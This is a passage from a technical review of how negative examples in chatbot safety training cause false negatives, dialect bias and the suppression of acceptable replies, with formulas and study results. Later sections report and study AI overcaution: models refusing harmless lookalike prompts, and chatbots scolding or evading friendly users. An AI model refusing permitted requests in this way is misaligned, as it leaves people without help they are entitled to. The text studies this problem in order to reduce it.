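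A model asked to write negatives sometimes writes an acceptable reply. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-3 for replies that reuse words from the conversation but are irrelevant to it. Annotators checked five replies to each of 100 conversations and found that 4.2% were acceptable. The rate was 1.4% for negatives written by people and 2.4% for an older method that blanks out words in a real reply and fills them in to suit another conversation. GPT-3 did worse when its prompt contained no examples. In the job conversation, it then wrote a reply that ended "Thanks for telling me at least a reason", which is a good answer. The average accuracy of Lee and colleagues' reply-selection model fell from 89.4% with two examples to 82.0% with none, and they blame such replies for much of the drop.

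Those negatives only had to be irrelevant. Das and Srihari's generator has to write unsocial replies, which are harder to define, and it learned from answers whose severity depended on the rule an annotator had in mind. Its rate of harmless replies could be much higher than 4%.

### How many negatives are acceptable?

A classifier can remove some of these mistakes, but it also makes its own. Das and Srihari's reranking classifier was 79.2% accurate. Assume that it makes errors equally often on social and unsocial replies. If π is the share of replies in a pool that are unsocial and *a* is the accuracy, the share of flagged replies that are acceptable is

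$$\frac{(1-\pi)(1-a)}{(1-\pi)(1-a)+\pi a}$$

The table applies this to pools of 1,000 replies.

| Unsocial replies in the pool | Unsocial and flagged | Acceptable and flagged | Acceptable share of flagged replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 206 | 96% |
| 5% | 40 | 198 | 83% |
| 20% | 158 | 166 | 51% |
| 80% | 634 | 42 | 6% |

If 5% of a chatbot's casual replies are unsocial, about five in six of the replies the classifier flags are acceptable. If 80% of a generator's replies are unsocial, only about one in 16 of the flagged replies is acceptable. This is a strong argument for using a generator, whatever the quality of its negatives in other respects.

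The 5% and 80% are guesses, and the classifier may be more or less accurate on chatbot replies than on its test set. The assumption of equal error rates is also doubtful. Das and Srihari's other classifier, which had similar accuracy and trained on the same data, labelled only 4 to 10% of human casual utterances as not casual. If the reranking classifier wrongly flags 4 to 10% of acceptable casual replies and still catches 79.2% of unsocial ones, between 49 and 71% of flagged replies are acceptable, so 83% is probably too high.

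These figures apply to a hard cut-off, such as the one in *Click*. Its classifier was 82.1% accurate, and if a fifth of the sampled replies were toxic, 47% of the flagged replies would be acceptable. Das and Srihari's ranking is less affected by such errors, because an acceptable reply with a wrongly low score may still rank above a clear insult, and training then teaches the model to prefer it to the insult.

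If the classifier's errors on an acceptable reply and an unsocial reply are independent, it gets both wrong in 4.3% of such pairs, which reverses their order. In another 33% it gets one wrong, so both land on the same side of the cut-off and their order depends on the exact scores. BLEU can reverse more pairs.

### Errors that affect some speakers more than others

Some acceptable replies are more likely to be flagged than others, although the calculation treats them all as equally likely. Toxicity classifiers tend to overestimate the toxicity of harmless text that mentions a minority identity, partly because the names of such groups often appear in abusive training examples. A sympathetic reply to someone whose family rejected them for being gay is therefore more likely to become a negative than the same reply to someone who quarrelled with their family about money.

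Dialect can have a similar effect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used grammar and spelling rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the rewriting. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average and by seven at most, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models.

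One prompt was a question about where to have a sick dog put down. A reward model scored the answer that offered sympathy and suggested a vet above "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" in mainstream English, but below it in African American Language. In preference training, the second ranking would make the sympathetic answer the rejected one.

The evidence is weaker that reward models penalise the dialect itself. On the rewritten texts, all 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher. On 2,365 pairs that included text by real speakers, mostly tweets, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no significant difference. Speakers had rated one set of the rewriting rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may partly have penalised odd-sounding text. The tweets are also an imperfect test because they came without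 prompts. But Mire and colleagues cite earlier work on toxicity detection, which found that tweets in the dialect were more likely to be labelled "offensive".

People sometimes disagree about whether a reply is acceptable, which leaves no agreed label to judge a classifier against. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" counted as rating it unsafe. A safety expert also labelled every conversation and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the expert saw a problem and most raters did not, and in 4% the reverse was true.

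A developer who used the expert's labels would train against many replies that most people accept. These replies aren't necessarily all false negatives, since an expert may see a danger that others miss. Some of the questions also concern political opinions and brand endorsements, which have little to do with unsocial behaviour. The conversations were adversarial, so people may agree more about everyday chat.

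*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange from this data in which a user says, "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

Many datasets, including ProsocialDialog, use three workers per label. If three people voted independently at these rates, a panel of Black raters would label the reply unsafe 78% of the time and a panel of White raters 30% of the time, so the label would depend mostly on who was on the panel. Homan and colleagues studied 252 raters in the United States and India and found that race and gender also interact, so balancing a panel by one characteristic at a time isn't enough. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception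 across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports the same for ratings of generated images.

A reply used as a negative example can be acceptable to most raters but not to the people it is about. Researchers who estimate the rate of false negatives therefore have to specify whose judgement they use.

### Are prohibitions easier to check than preferences?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that "what is wrong with this reply?" is an easier question than "which reply is better?" A preference depends on the person and the situation, and it mixes accuracy, tone, length and other qualities. A prohibition is supposed to be simpler because it either applies or doesn't, is independent of other prohibitions, can be verified without knowing everything else people want, and stays the same across contexts. If this is right, false negatives should be rare, because anyone could check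 whether a reply breaks a rule.

This is plausible for some prohibitions, such as one on working malware, because whether a reply contains malware doesn't depend much on who is asking or how they feel. It is much less plausible for unsocial replies. The raters of the lynching exchange disagreed about whether a prohibition applied. Rules of thumb can conflict, as they did over the chatbot's answer about marijuana, so they are not independent. The same words can also be kind in reply to one remark and unsocial in reply to another.

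Cheng also argues that after enough prohibitions, the remaining replies will be roughly acceptable, because each prohibition removes some replies and never restores any. The premise is true by definition, but it also means that good replies removed by mistake are never restored. If each of 50 prohibitions wrongly excludes 2% of the remaining good replies, only 36% of the good replies survive.

Cheng's position paper has no experiments of its own. Some of its main evidence comes from mathematics, where training against wrong answers works well. But a program can check a mathematical answer, so there are few false negatives. Cheng also accepts that "appropriate tone" may be hard to define through prohibitions, and tone is much of what makes a reply rude.

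It would still help to follow Cheng's suggestion and ask annotators what is wrong with a reply instead of which of two replies is better. If nobody can name a fault in a reply treated as a negative, it is probably a false negative.

### Why harder negatives raise the risk

A search for hard negatives looks for replies that resemble good ones, so it is especially likely to find replies that are themselves good. With the weighting of Robinson and colleagues, the share of these false negatives can rise quickly as β increases. Suppose 1% of all replies are acceptable, with a cosine similarity of 0.60 to the context, and the rest have a cosine similarity of 0.10. At a temperature of 0.5, acceptable replies make up 2.7% of the weighted negatives when β is 1, 6.9% when β is 2 and 60% when β is 5.

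In *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for Dialogues*, Penha and Hauff (2022) saw this happen in real conversations, most of them about computer problems. They trained embedding models to find the right reply to a conversation among all the replies in a dataset. They drew the negatives at random or found them with a keyword search or another embedding model. The table shows how often the recorded reply was among the trained model's first ten results and, in brackets, how many of 30 negatives Penha and Hauff found acceptable when they checked them by hand.

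| Dataset | Random negatives | Keyword search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANtIS | 30.7% (0) | 27.1% (0) | 14.6% (11) |
| MSDialog | 38.7% (0) | 31.6% (4) | 30.6% (4) |
| Ubuntu | 12.8% (0) | 8.7% (2) | 5.1% (15) |

A third of the negatives from the embedding search were acceptable replies, and models trained on them did worst on every dataset. In one case, a user asked when Dapper, the next version of Ubuntu, would come out. A message saying it might be delayed was treated as a negative, although it answers the question.

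The hand check covered only three conversations per dataset, so the counts are rough. False negatives also can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because keyword search produced none in the MANtIS sample, yet accuracy still fell on that dataset. The test counts only the recorded reply as correct, so a model that ranked other good replies first would also lose points.

Sampling negatives from the chatbot being trained carries a similar risk, which grows as the chatbot improves. If the share of unsocial replies falls from 5% to 1%, the share of flagged replies that are actually acceptable rises from 83% to 96%, assuming the classifier has the same error rate on acceptable and unsocial replies.

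### A loss that allows for hidden good replies

Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, developed the correction for acceptable replies that Robinson and colleagues combined with hard negatives. It needs no labels for the negatives, only their share of acceptable replies, ρ, and some known good replies to stand in for the hidden ones. With these, the estimated average of $e^{s/\tau}$ over the truly bad replies is

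$$g = \max\left\{\frac{1}{1-\rho}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s^-_k/\tau} - \frac{\rho}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s^+_j/\tau}\right),\; e^{-1/\tau}\right\}$$

Here *N* is the number of negatives and *M* the number of known good replies. The second term in the braces is the lowest value the true average could have, since no cosine is below −1. It prevents the estimate from becoming negative. The loss is InfoNCE with the sum over negatives replaced by *Ng*:

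$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+N g}$$

Suppose one of ten negatives is actually acceptable, so ρ is 10%. The known good reply and the mislabeled one both have a cosine of 0.60, the nine bad replies have a cosine of 0.10, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing each cosine by the temperature and exponentiating gives 3.32 for each good reply and 1.22 for each bad one. The average over the ten negatives is 1.43. Subtracting 10% of 3.32 from this average and dividing by 0.9 gives 1.22, which is exactly the average for the bad replies.

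The table compares the result with ordinary InfoNCE and with the ideal case, in which all ten negatives are bad. The pulls and pushes are the gradients of the loss with respect to the cosines.

| | Ordinary InfoNCE | Debiased loss | Ten truly bad negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Pull on the known good reply | 1.62 | 2.05 | 1.57 |
| Push on the hidden good reply | 0.38 | 0.47 | – |
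| Pull minus push | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

The debiased loss matches the ideal case on average, but it pushes harder than before on the acceptable reply hidden among the negatives, because dividing by 0.9 strengthens every negative. It compensates by pulling harder on the known good reply. This may be good enough for photographs of cats, since a network that learns to pull one cat photograph closer will tend to pull the others closer too. A question about a dead cat's age and a simple "I'm so sorry" have less in common, so pulling one closer may do little for the other.

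The correction can also subtract too much. Ten random negatives contain no acceptable reply 35% of the time, but the formula still subtracts the same amount. At a temperature of 0.1, the ten bad replies in such a batch average 2.7, and the formula subtracts 40.3. The estimate drops to its floor, and the batch no longer trains the model to lower the score of any negative.

In image tests, the debiased loss improved accuracy on the STL10 benchmark by 4.26%. Using more than one known good example per image helped further, which is another reason to collect several good replies to each remark in dialogue. In text tests, sentence embeddings improved on four of six classification tasks. With ρ at 1%, accuracy on product reviews rose from 81.3% to 82.9%, but accuracy on movie reviews fell from 76.8% to 76.2%.

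*Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) points out that the loss uses one value of ρ for every example. This is clearly wrong for conversation, since far more replies suit "I had a bad day" than "What time does the shop close?" *I-Con* (2025) objects that the corrected formula no longer defines a true probability distribution over the candidates, which makes it hard to carry over to other tasks. The paper suggests putting the uncertainty into the target instead. For example, the target could assign 90% to the known good reply and 1% to each of ten negatives. Training would then stop pushing a negative away once its probability had fallen to 1%.

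### Filtering and relabelling

A developer can also try to find and remove the false negatives. Most work on this comes from document search, where hard negatives are passages that look relevant but supposedly aren't. The filter that needs the least compute drops any negative that scores too close to the known positive. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) tuned three such rules, and the best limits were a fixed score of 0.6, 0.15 below the positive's score, and 90% of the positive's score.

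If the positive has a cosine of 0.60, the three limits are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.54. A bad reply with a cosine of 0.55 passes only the fixed limit, 0.60. The main weakness of filtering by similarity is that a filter strict enough to keep good replies out of the negatives will often also remove bad replies like the polite endorsement of theft, which is close to the conversation for the same reasons as a good reply.

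Penha and Hauff tested a simple version by using the embedding search's results ranked 91 to 100 instead of the top ten. Accuracy rose from 14.6% to 31.6% on MANtIS, from 30.6% to 39.7% on MSDialog and from 5.1% to 10.7% on Ubuntu. This removed most of the damage, but accuracy was only about one point higher than with random negatives on MANtIS (30.7%) and MSDialog (38.7%), and it was lower on Ubuntu (12.8%).

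*Challenging Instances are Worth Learning* (2021) generates several replies to a garbled version of the conversation and keeps as a negative the one to which a language model assigns the lowest probability. If even that reply sounds too natural, it uses a random utterance instead. This makes sense when a negative only has to be irrelevant, but it would work badly for unsocial replies because the dangerous ones often sound the most natural.

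A more accurate filter reads the context and the reply together instead of comparing two embeddings. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, describes this as more powerful but compute-intensive. In one of its examples, dealing with false negatives raised a search model's score from 81.9 to 84.1 on questions typed into Google. Recent systems use a large language model for this. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) has the cheap GPT-4o-mini scan all the training examples and the stronger GPT-4o recheck the ones it flags. It then compares three ways to deal with a false negative: dropping the whole training example, dropping only the false negative, and relabelling it as a positive.

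A second check can remove most of the acceptable replies that were wrongly flagged. Suppose a stronger judge is 95% accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first classifier's. In the casual pool, where 5% of replies are unsocial, 83% of the replies flagged by the first classifier are acceptable. That share falls to 21% if training keeps only the replies that both flag. With the stronger judge alone, it would be 50%.

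Relabelling negatives as positives is riskier for safety than for search, because a chatbot that learns from an unsocial reply becomes more likely to say it, while a search engine that learns from a wrong passage returns a poor result. If 80% of a generator's replies are unsocial and the 79.2% accurate classifier decides which to relabel, 51% of the new positives are unsocial. With the 95% accurate judge, 17% still are. Dropping a doubtful reply loses only one training example. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* replaces dropped negatives with newly generated ones, but these would need checking too.

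A stronger model's judgement also isn't neutral. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) had several language models rate the safety of the same answers in English. Their ratings mostly agreed on violence. In a category that included advice in regulated fields, Claude Haiku rated most answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges were more lenient. A developer who relabelled with Haiku would keep as negatives many helpful answers that another judge would accept. If the original judge and the stronger model share a bias against a dialect, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so relabelling will help least with replies in that dialect, where it is most needed.

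### Preference losses that allow for wrong labels

*ARHN* (2026), which relabels search negatives with open models, also describes losses that reduce the effect of wrong labels without identifying them. Similar losses exist for preference training. They assume that a known share ε of the pairs is in the wrong order. With *m* for the difference between DPO's rewards for the chosen and rejected replies, the simplest version mixes the two possible orders:

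$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss has a minimum where σ(*m*) equals 1 − ε, while ordinary DPO's loss has none. If ε is 10%, training moves the model's confidence in each pair's label toward 90%.

This gives an acceptable reply on the rejected side little protection, because the minimum is far from where training starts. With β at 0.1 and ε at 10%, training reaches it only after making the chosen reply about 3.5 billion times as probable, relative to the rejected one, as it was at the start. The push at the start is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for DPO. With ε at 40%, training reaches the minimum at a factor of about 58, but the model then also learns little from correct pairs.

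Another version subtracts the expected effect of the wrong labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random label errors, this loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. It has the same drawback as the debiased contrastive loss. With a label error rate ε of 10%, the gradient weight on every pair at the start of training rises from 0.5 to 0.625, so an acceptable reply on the rejected side loses probability faster at first. Only other pairs, with similar replies on the chosen side, correct this.

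Neither formula quite fits the usual false negative in dialogue, because both assume that one order is right and the other wrong. If both replies are acceptable, they should be tied. The smoothed loss treats a pair as a tie only when ε is 50%, and a developer could use that value for pairs that annotators or judges disagree about.

Both formulas also assume that labeling errors are equally likely for every pair. Suppose that 10% of all labels are wrong, but 40% are wrong when the reply is in African American Language. With ε at 10%, the smoothed loss trains the model to be 90% sure of those pairs, when the labels justify only 60%. The corrected loss also fails on these pairs, because when it wrongly lowers the score of a good reply in that dialect, fewer similar replies are labeled as chosen to offset the error.

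## How training on negatives suppresses acceptable replies

Training on negatives can make an acceptable reply less probable if a classifier mislabels it as bad. This can also happen when every label is correct, because training against a bad reply changes the probabilities of other replies too. Suppose someone says their cat has died, and training makes the chatbot less likely to reply "It was just a cat." The chatbot may also become less likely to ask "How old was she?", even though nobody labelled that question as bad.

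### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so if a bad reply becomes less probable, at least one other reply must become more probable. Ren and Sutherland (2024) show in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that the probability goes mostly to whichever reply was already the most probable, and that the rest can become less probable. They call this the squeezing effect.

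It follows from the way softmax turns scores into probabilities. To keep the example small, suppose a chatbot chooses among four complete replies. One training step of size η lowers the log-probability of the bad reply by changing the scores *z* as follows:

$$\Delta z_{\text{bad}} = -\eta\,(1-p_{\text{bad}}), \qquad \Delta z_v = \eta\,p_v \;\text{ for every other reply } v$$

*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that the same pattern holds for reinforcement learning. The table shows one step with η = 1, first for a bad reply that was already unlikely and then for a likely one.

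| Reply | Before, bad reply unlikely | After | Before, bad reply likely | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry to hear that." | 80% | 89.0% | 40.4% | 59.9% |
| "How old was she?" | 15% | 8.7% | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| "Do you want to talk about her?" | 4% | 2.1% | 2.02% | 2.04% |
| "It was just a cat." | 1% | 0.2% | 50% | 30.0% |

When the bad reply starts at 1% probability, it loses less than one percentage point, but the stock condolence gains nine. Nearly all of that gain comes from the two kind questions, which lose more than 40% of their probability. When the bad reply starts at 50%, all three kind replies gain probability.

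For small steps, a short formula gives the winners and losers:

$$\Delta \log p_v \approx \eta\,(p_v - S), \qquad S = \sum_{u \neq \text{bad}} p_u^2 - p_{\text{bad}}(1-p_{\text{bad}})$$

Here *S* is the average change in score, weighted by probability, for a step size of 1. In the first case it is 0.65, so only a reply with a probability above 65% can gain. In the second case it is negative, so every reply except the bad one gains. Squeezing is therefore worst when the model strongly favours one reply and the bad reply is already rare. A chatbot that has had some safety training is likely to meet both conditions.

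*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical classifiers, so it isn't specific to language. The effect does depend on the loss function. The example lowers the bad reply's log-probability, as Click and DPO do, and that push stays strong however rare the reply becomes. Unlikelihood training pushes a rare reply down only weakly, so it would barely lower the probability of the kind questions or of the insult itself.

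Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in real models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of several kinds of reply to 500 of the prompts. All the replies they tracked became less probable, including the chosen replies, the rejected ones and rewordings of both. The probability of whichever word the model ranked first at each position rose instead. The log-probability of these top-ranked words, summed over a reply, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen replies by less, from −130 to −90.

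These top-ranked words are whatever the model favoured before training, so they don't necessarily form a good reply. Ren and Sutherland suggest that these words' growing dominance may explain why models repeat phrases after too much DPO. Training also lowered the probability of similar replies it hadn't used, and rewordings of the rejected replies fell faster than rewordings of the chosen ones.

The cat example leaves out that DPO also pulls a good reply up. If training pulled up "How old was she?" as strongly as it pushed down the insult, the changes to all the other scores would cancel, and the question would be certain to gain probability. This guarantee fails in real models for two reasons. First, their replies consist of many tokens, so once the good and bad replies diverge, the pull and the push apply to predictions made after different words and no longer cancel. Second, training cannot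 change one score alone, because the network computes all of them from the same internal state.

### Why the preferred reply can lose too

A language model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each word's score is the dot product of its own vector with this shared state. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied how the shared state leads to likelihood displacement, in which the preferred reply becomes less probable during training meant to favour it.

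Suppose the vectors have one dimension, which runs from disagreement to agreement. "Yes" is at 1, "No" at −1 and the more emphatic "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is −1 − (−2) = 1, so the hidden state moves towards "Yes".

| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
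|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | −1 | 85% | 67.7% |
| Never | −2 | −2 | 10% | 2.9% |
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 5% | 29.4% |

The step is a success by DPO's standard because "No" is now 23 times as probable as "Never", up from 8.5 times. But the probability of "No" has fallen by 17 percentage points, and the opposite answer is almost six times as probable as before.

Razin and colleagues produced the same result in real models. They asked each model to say in one word whether it agreed with a single statement, and trained it with DPO to prefer one word over another. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten statements.

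| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Different words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None notable |

Other spellings of the preferred word gained probability in every row. In the last row they gained the most, so the answer kept its meaning even though the exact word lost almost all its probability. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement. They call displacement catastrophic when probability moves to something much worse. The catastrophic cases in the table all involve two words with similar meanings. Training on a single statement is an extreme setting, but it rules out long replies and conflicts between training examples as explanations.

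### Refusal training that made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried something closer to ordinary safety training. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to refuse many harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They marked a refusal as preferred over any other answer, and used a reward model to choose when both answers had the same label.

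DPO on these pairs was supposed to make the models refuse more, but Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpful answers, so the models were not trading safety for helpfulness.

The training pairs probably caused this. The models already refused so often that both answers were refusals in more than 70% of pairs. Training then had to separate two good answers, much like "No" and "Never", and probability shifted to answers that complied. Razin and colleagues found the same damage when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

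To predict which pairs are dangerous, they derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $s^+$ be the sum of the model's hidden states while it processes the preferred reply, and $s^-$ the same sum for the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES} = s^+ \cdot s^- - \lVert s^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two replies more similarly. The formula has the same form as the condition in the one-dimensional example, where (−1)(−2) − (−1)² equals 1 and "No" loses probability. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a general preference dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred replies lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict the losses.

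On SORRY-Bench, refusal rates rose when only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores were kept. The scores were first corrected for length, because longer rejected replies tend to score higher. Keeping up to 15% of pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. These models had only one task, and the experiment did not test whether they also began to refuse harmless requests.

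The filter conflicts with some advice on hard negatives. "You should talk to that idiot" and "You should talk to that person" make a useful pair because only the insult differs. But the model's hidden states before each word are identical, so the pair's CHES score is zero. Pairs whose summed vectors differ but have equal length always score below zero. A strict filter would therefore discard the pair that best isolates the offensive word. The score may exaggerate the danger here, since the shared words cancel in the loss and only the vectors for "idiot" and "person" matter.

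Pairing a polite endorsement of theft with a polite objection to it may be safer than their shared topic and tone suggest. On SORRY-Bench, pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low scores. The risk depends on how the model represents the replies, which a developer has to measure.

### The same problem in reinforcement learning

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method for training reasoning models, also pushes answers down. The model writes several answers to a question, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training raises the right ones and lowers the wrong ones. If *p* is the share of right answers, the weights on each right and each wrong answer are

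$$w^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad w^- = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If seven of eight answers are right, each right answer has a weight of 0.38 and the wrong one has a weight of 2.65, so training pushes the model away from the wrong answer seven times as hard as it pulls it toward each right one. The same would be true of a chatbot that was rude in one reply out of eight. As the chatbot improved, training would push it harder away from each remaining rude reply.

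Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how training on negatives affects the right answers. They had three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters each write eight answers to every mathematics question, and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. They then made a single update on each question, restoring the original model before the next.

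For many questions, the right answers became only slightly more probable, or less probable. When the researchers removed the penalty on wrong answers, the probability of the right ones rose much more, several times as much on some questions. The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right, such as a correct solution in the wrong format, so penalizing those answers had also made the good reasoning in them less probable.

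But when Deng and colleagues removed the penalty on wrong answers altogether, the average performance of the model they tested was 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO. The model was learning something useful from the wrong answers, even though training on them also made right answers less probable. They therefore kept the negatives but weakened the penalty on the tokens that most reduced the probability of right answers. This improved results on mathematics tests for models with up to 3 billion parameters.

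Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found a more severe version of this effect in models that answer questions with a search engine. Between about steps 60 and 120 of training, the probability of correct responses fell steadily while the average reward kept rising, so the reward alone did not reveal the problem. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the updates became very large, and training collapsed.

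By training step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response, and GRPO penalised that search along with the mistake that followed. Training could similarly penalise the sympathetic opening of a chatbot's reply that ends with dangerous advice.

Even without a collapse, the model's output can become less varied. *SPS* (2026) describes how repeatedly lowering the probability of rare tokens concentrates probability on the dominant ones, so the model has fewer approaches to try. Some loss of variety is acceptable in mathematics, because one correct method is enough. In conversation, a chatbot that answers every misfortune with "I'm sorry to hear that" is a worse chatbot, but a safety classifier would not flag its replies.

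### What suppression looks like in conversation

Ordinary DPO made Kim and Lee's chatbot evasive even with friendly users, which is the clearest sign of suppression in dialogue. Each training pair consisted of two of the model's ordinary replies, so both may have been acceptable in many pairs, as with the pairs of refusals that harmed Llama's training. Adversarial DPO, which used plainly toxic replies as negatives, avoided most of the evasiveness. Clearly bad negatives may therefore suppress good replies less than mediocre negatives do, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

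For CRINGE, Adolphs and colleagues measured safety on toxic comments and quality on friendly conversations. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever a remark looked hostile could do well on both, because the safety classifier would rate the change of subject as safe and the friendly conversations would never prompt one. The loss may also encourage safe but generic wording, because the alternative whose probability it raises at each position is one of the model's own top-ranked words.

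The results for *Click* are more reassuring. Its replies were more varied than those of a model fine-tuned only on safe replies, whereas squeezing should make replies more uniform. They were slightly less predictable to a larger chatbot, with a perplexity of 6.48 against 5.23. With Click, 49% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with only 14% with GeDi, which adjusts word probabilities during generation instead of retraining the chatbot.

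One reason may be that Click's negatives come from the chatbot itself, so they start out fairly probable. But with its margin of 20, training keeps lowering a bad reply's probability long after the reply has become rare, which is when squeezing is worst. The tests did not track individual good replies, so they could have missed the loss of some.

Das and Srihari describe a related failure, "over-generalizing negative patterns". For example, a chatbot recommended anger at a driver who had thrown up. But the models in their audit had learned to disapprove through maximum-likelihood training, without any negatives.

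A chatbot that scolds harmless people may have been trained too strongly against bad replies, or it may have learned to give disapproving replies in too many situations. Kinder replies become less likely in both cases, but weakening the training against bad replies would help only in the first.

### Tests built from harmless lookalikes

Researchers who study assistants measure a version of this problem called over-refusal. Their tests use harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use five of these tests:

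| Test | Harmless lookalikes | How researchers made them |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Wrote them by hand, with checks by experts |
| CoCoNot | 379 | Expanded handwritten examples with GPT-4, with checks by people and models |
| OR-Bench | 1,319 | Had Mixtral write them from toxic words, with checks by several models |
| OKTest | 300 | Had GPT-4 write them from toxic words, with checks by people |
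| PHTest | 3,269 | Generated them with a tool called AutoDAN, with checks by GPT-4 |

XSTest also contains 300 prompts that really are harmful. Without them, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts. But Qwen answered only 34% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, and Llama answered 59%. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together throughout training.

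Their explanation is that an update on one prompt changes the model's answers to another in proportion to how similarly the model processes the two. They measured this similarity by comparing gradients, the changes each prompt would make to the network's weights. Harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes had very similar gradients, and this remained true after ordinary fine-tuning. Partway through training, the probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10%.

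Strong defences against attack can make a model refuse far more harmless requests. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set. The original model refused 53% of them. After latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to refuse while an algorithm disturbs its internal states, it refused 99%. These prompts are all meant to look harmful, so the model would refuse a much smaller share of everyday requests.

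Such tests would need changes before they could detect suppression in a chatbot. Lu and colleagues count refusals by searching for typical phrases, so they would miss a chatbot that answers a harmless remark by suggesting a conversation about paddleboarding. A condolence could also count as a refusal, because their separate measure of refusal probability includes the phrase "I'm really sorry", which a kind person might say to someone whose cat has died.

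A better test for dialogue would pair hostile remarks with harmless ones that use similar words, such as "I could murder a pizza". It would also compare the probabilities of several good replies to each remark before and after training. This would show whether good replies had become less probable, even if the chatbot's most probable reply stayed the same.

### Keeping good replies probable

The most common safeguard is to continue maximum-likelihood training on good replies alongside the contrastive loss, as Click, CRINGE and Das and Srihari's method all do. In Razin and colleagues' SORRY-Bench experiment, adding such a term to DPO stopped refusal rates from falling, and filtering out pairs whose two replies were similar raised them further. The term protects only the replies in the training data and those that resemble them, so training on one condolence may do little to protect a reply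 that asks the cat's age. Training on several different good replies to each remark would protect a wider range.

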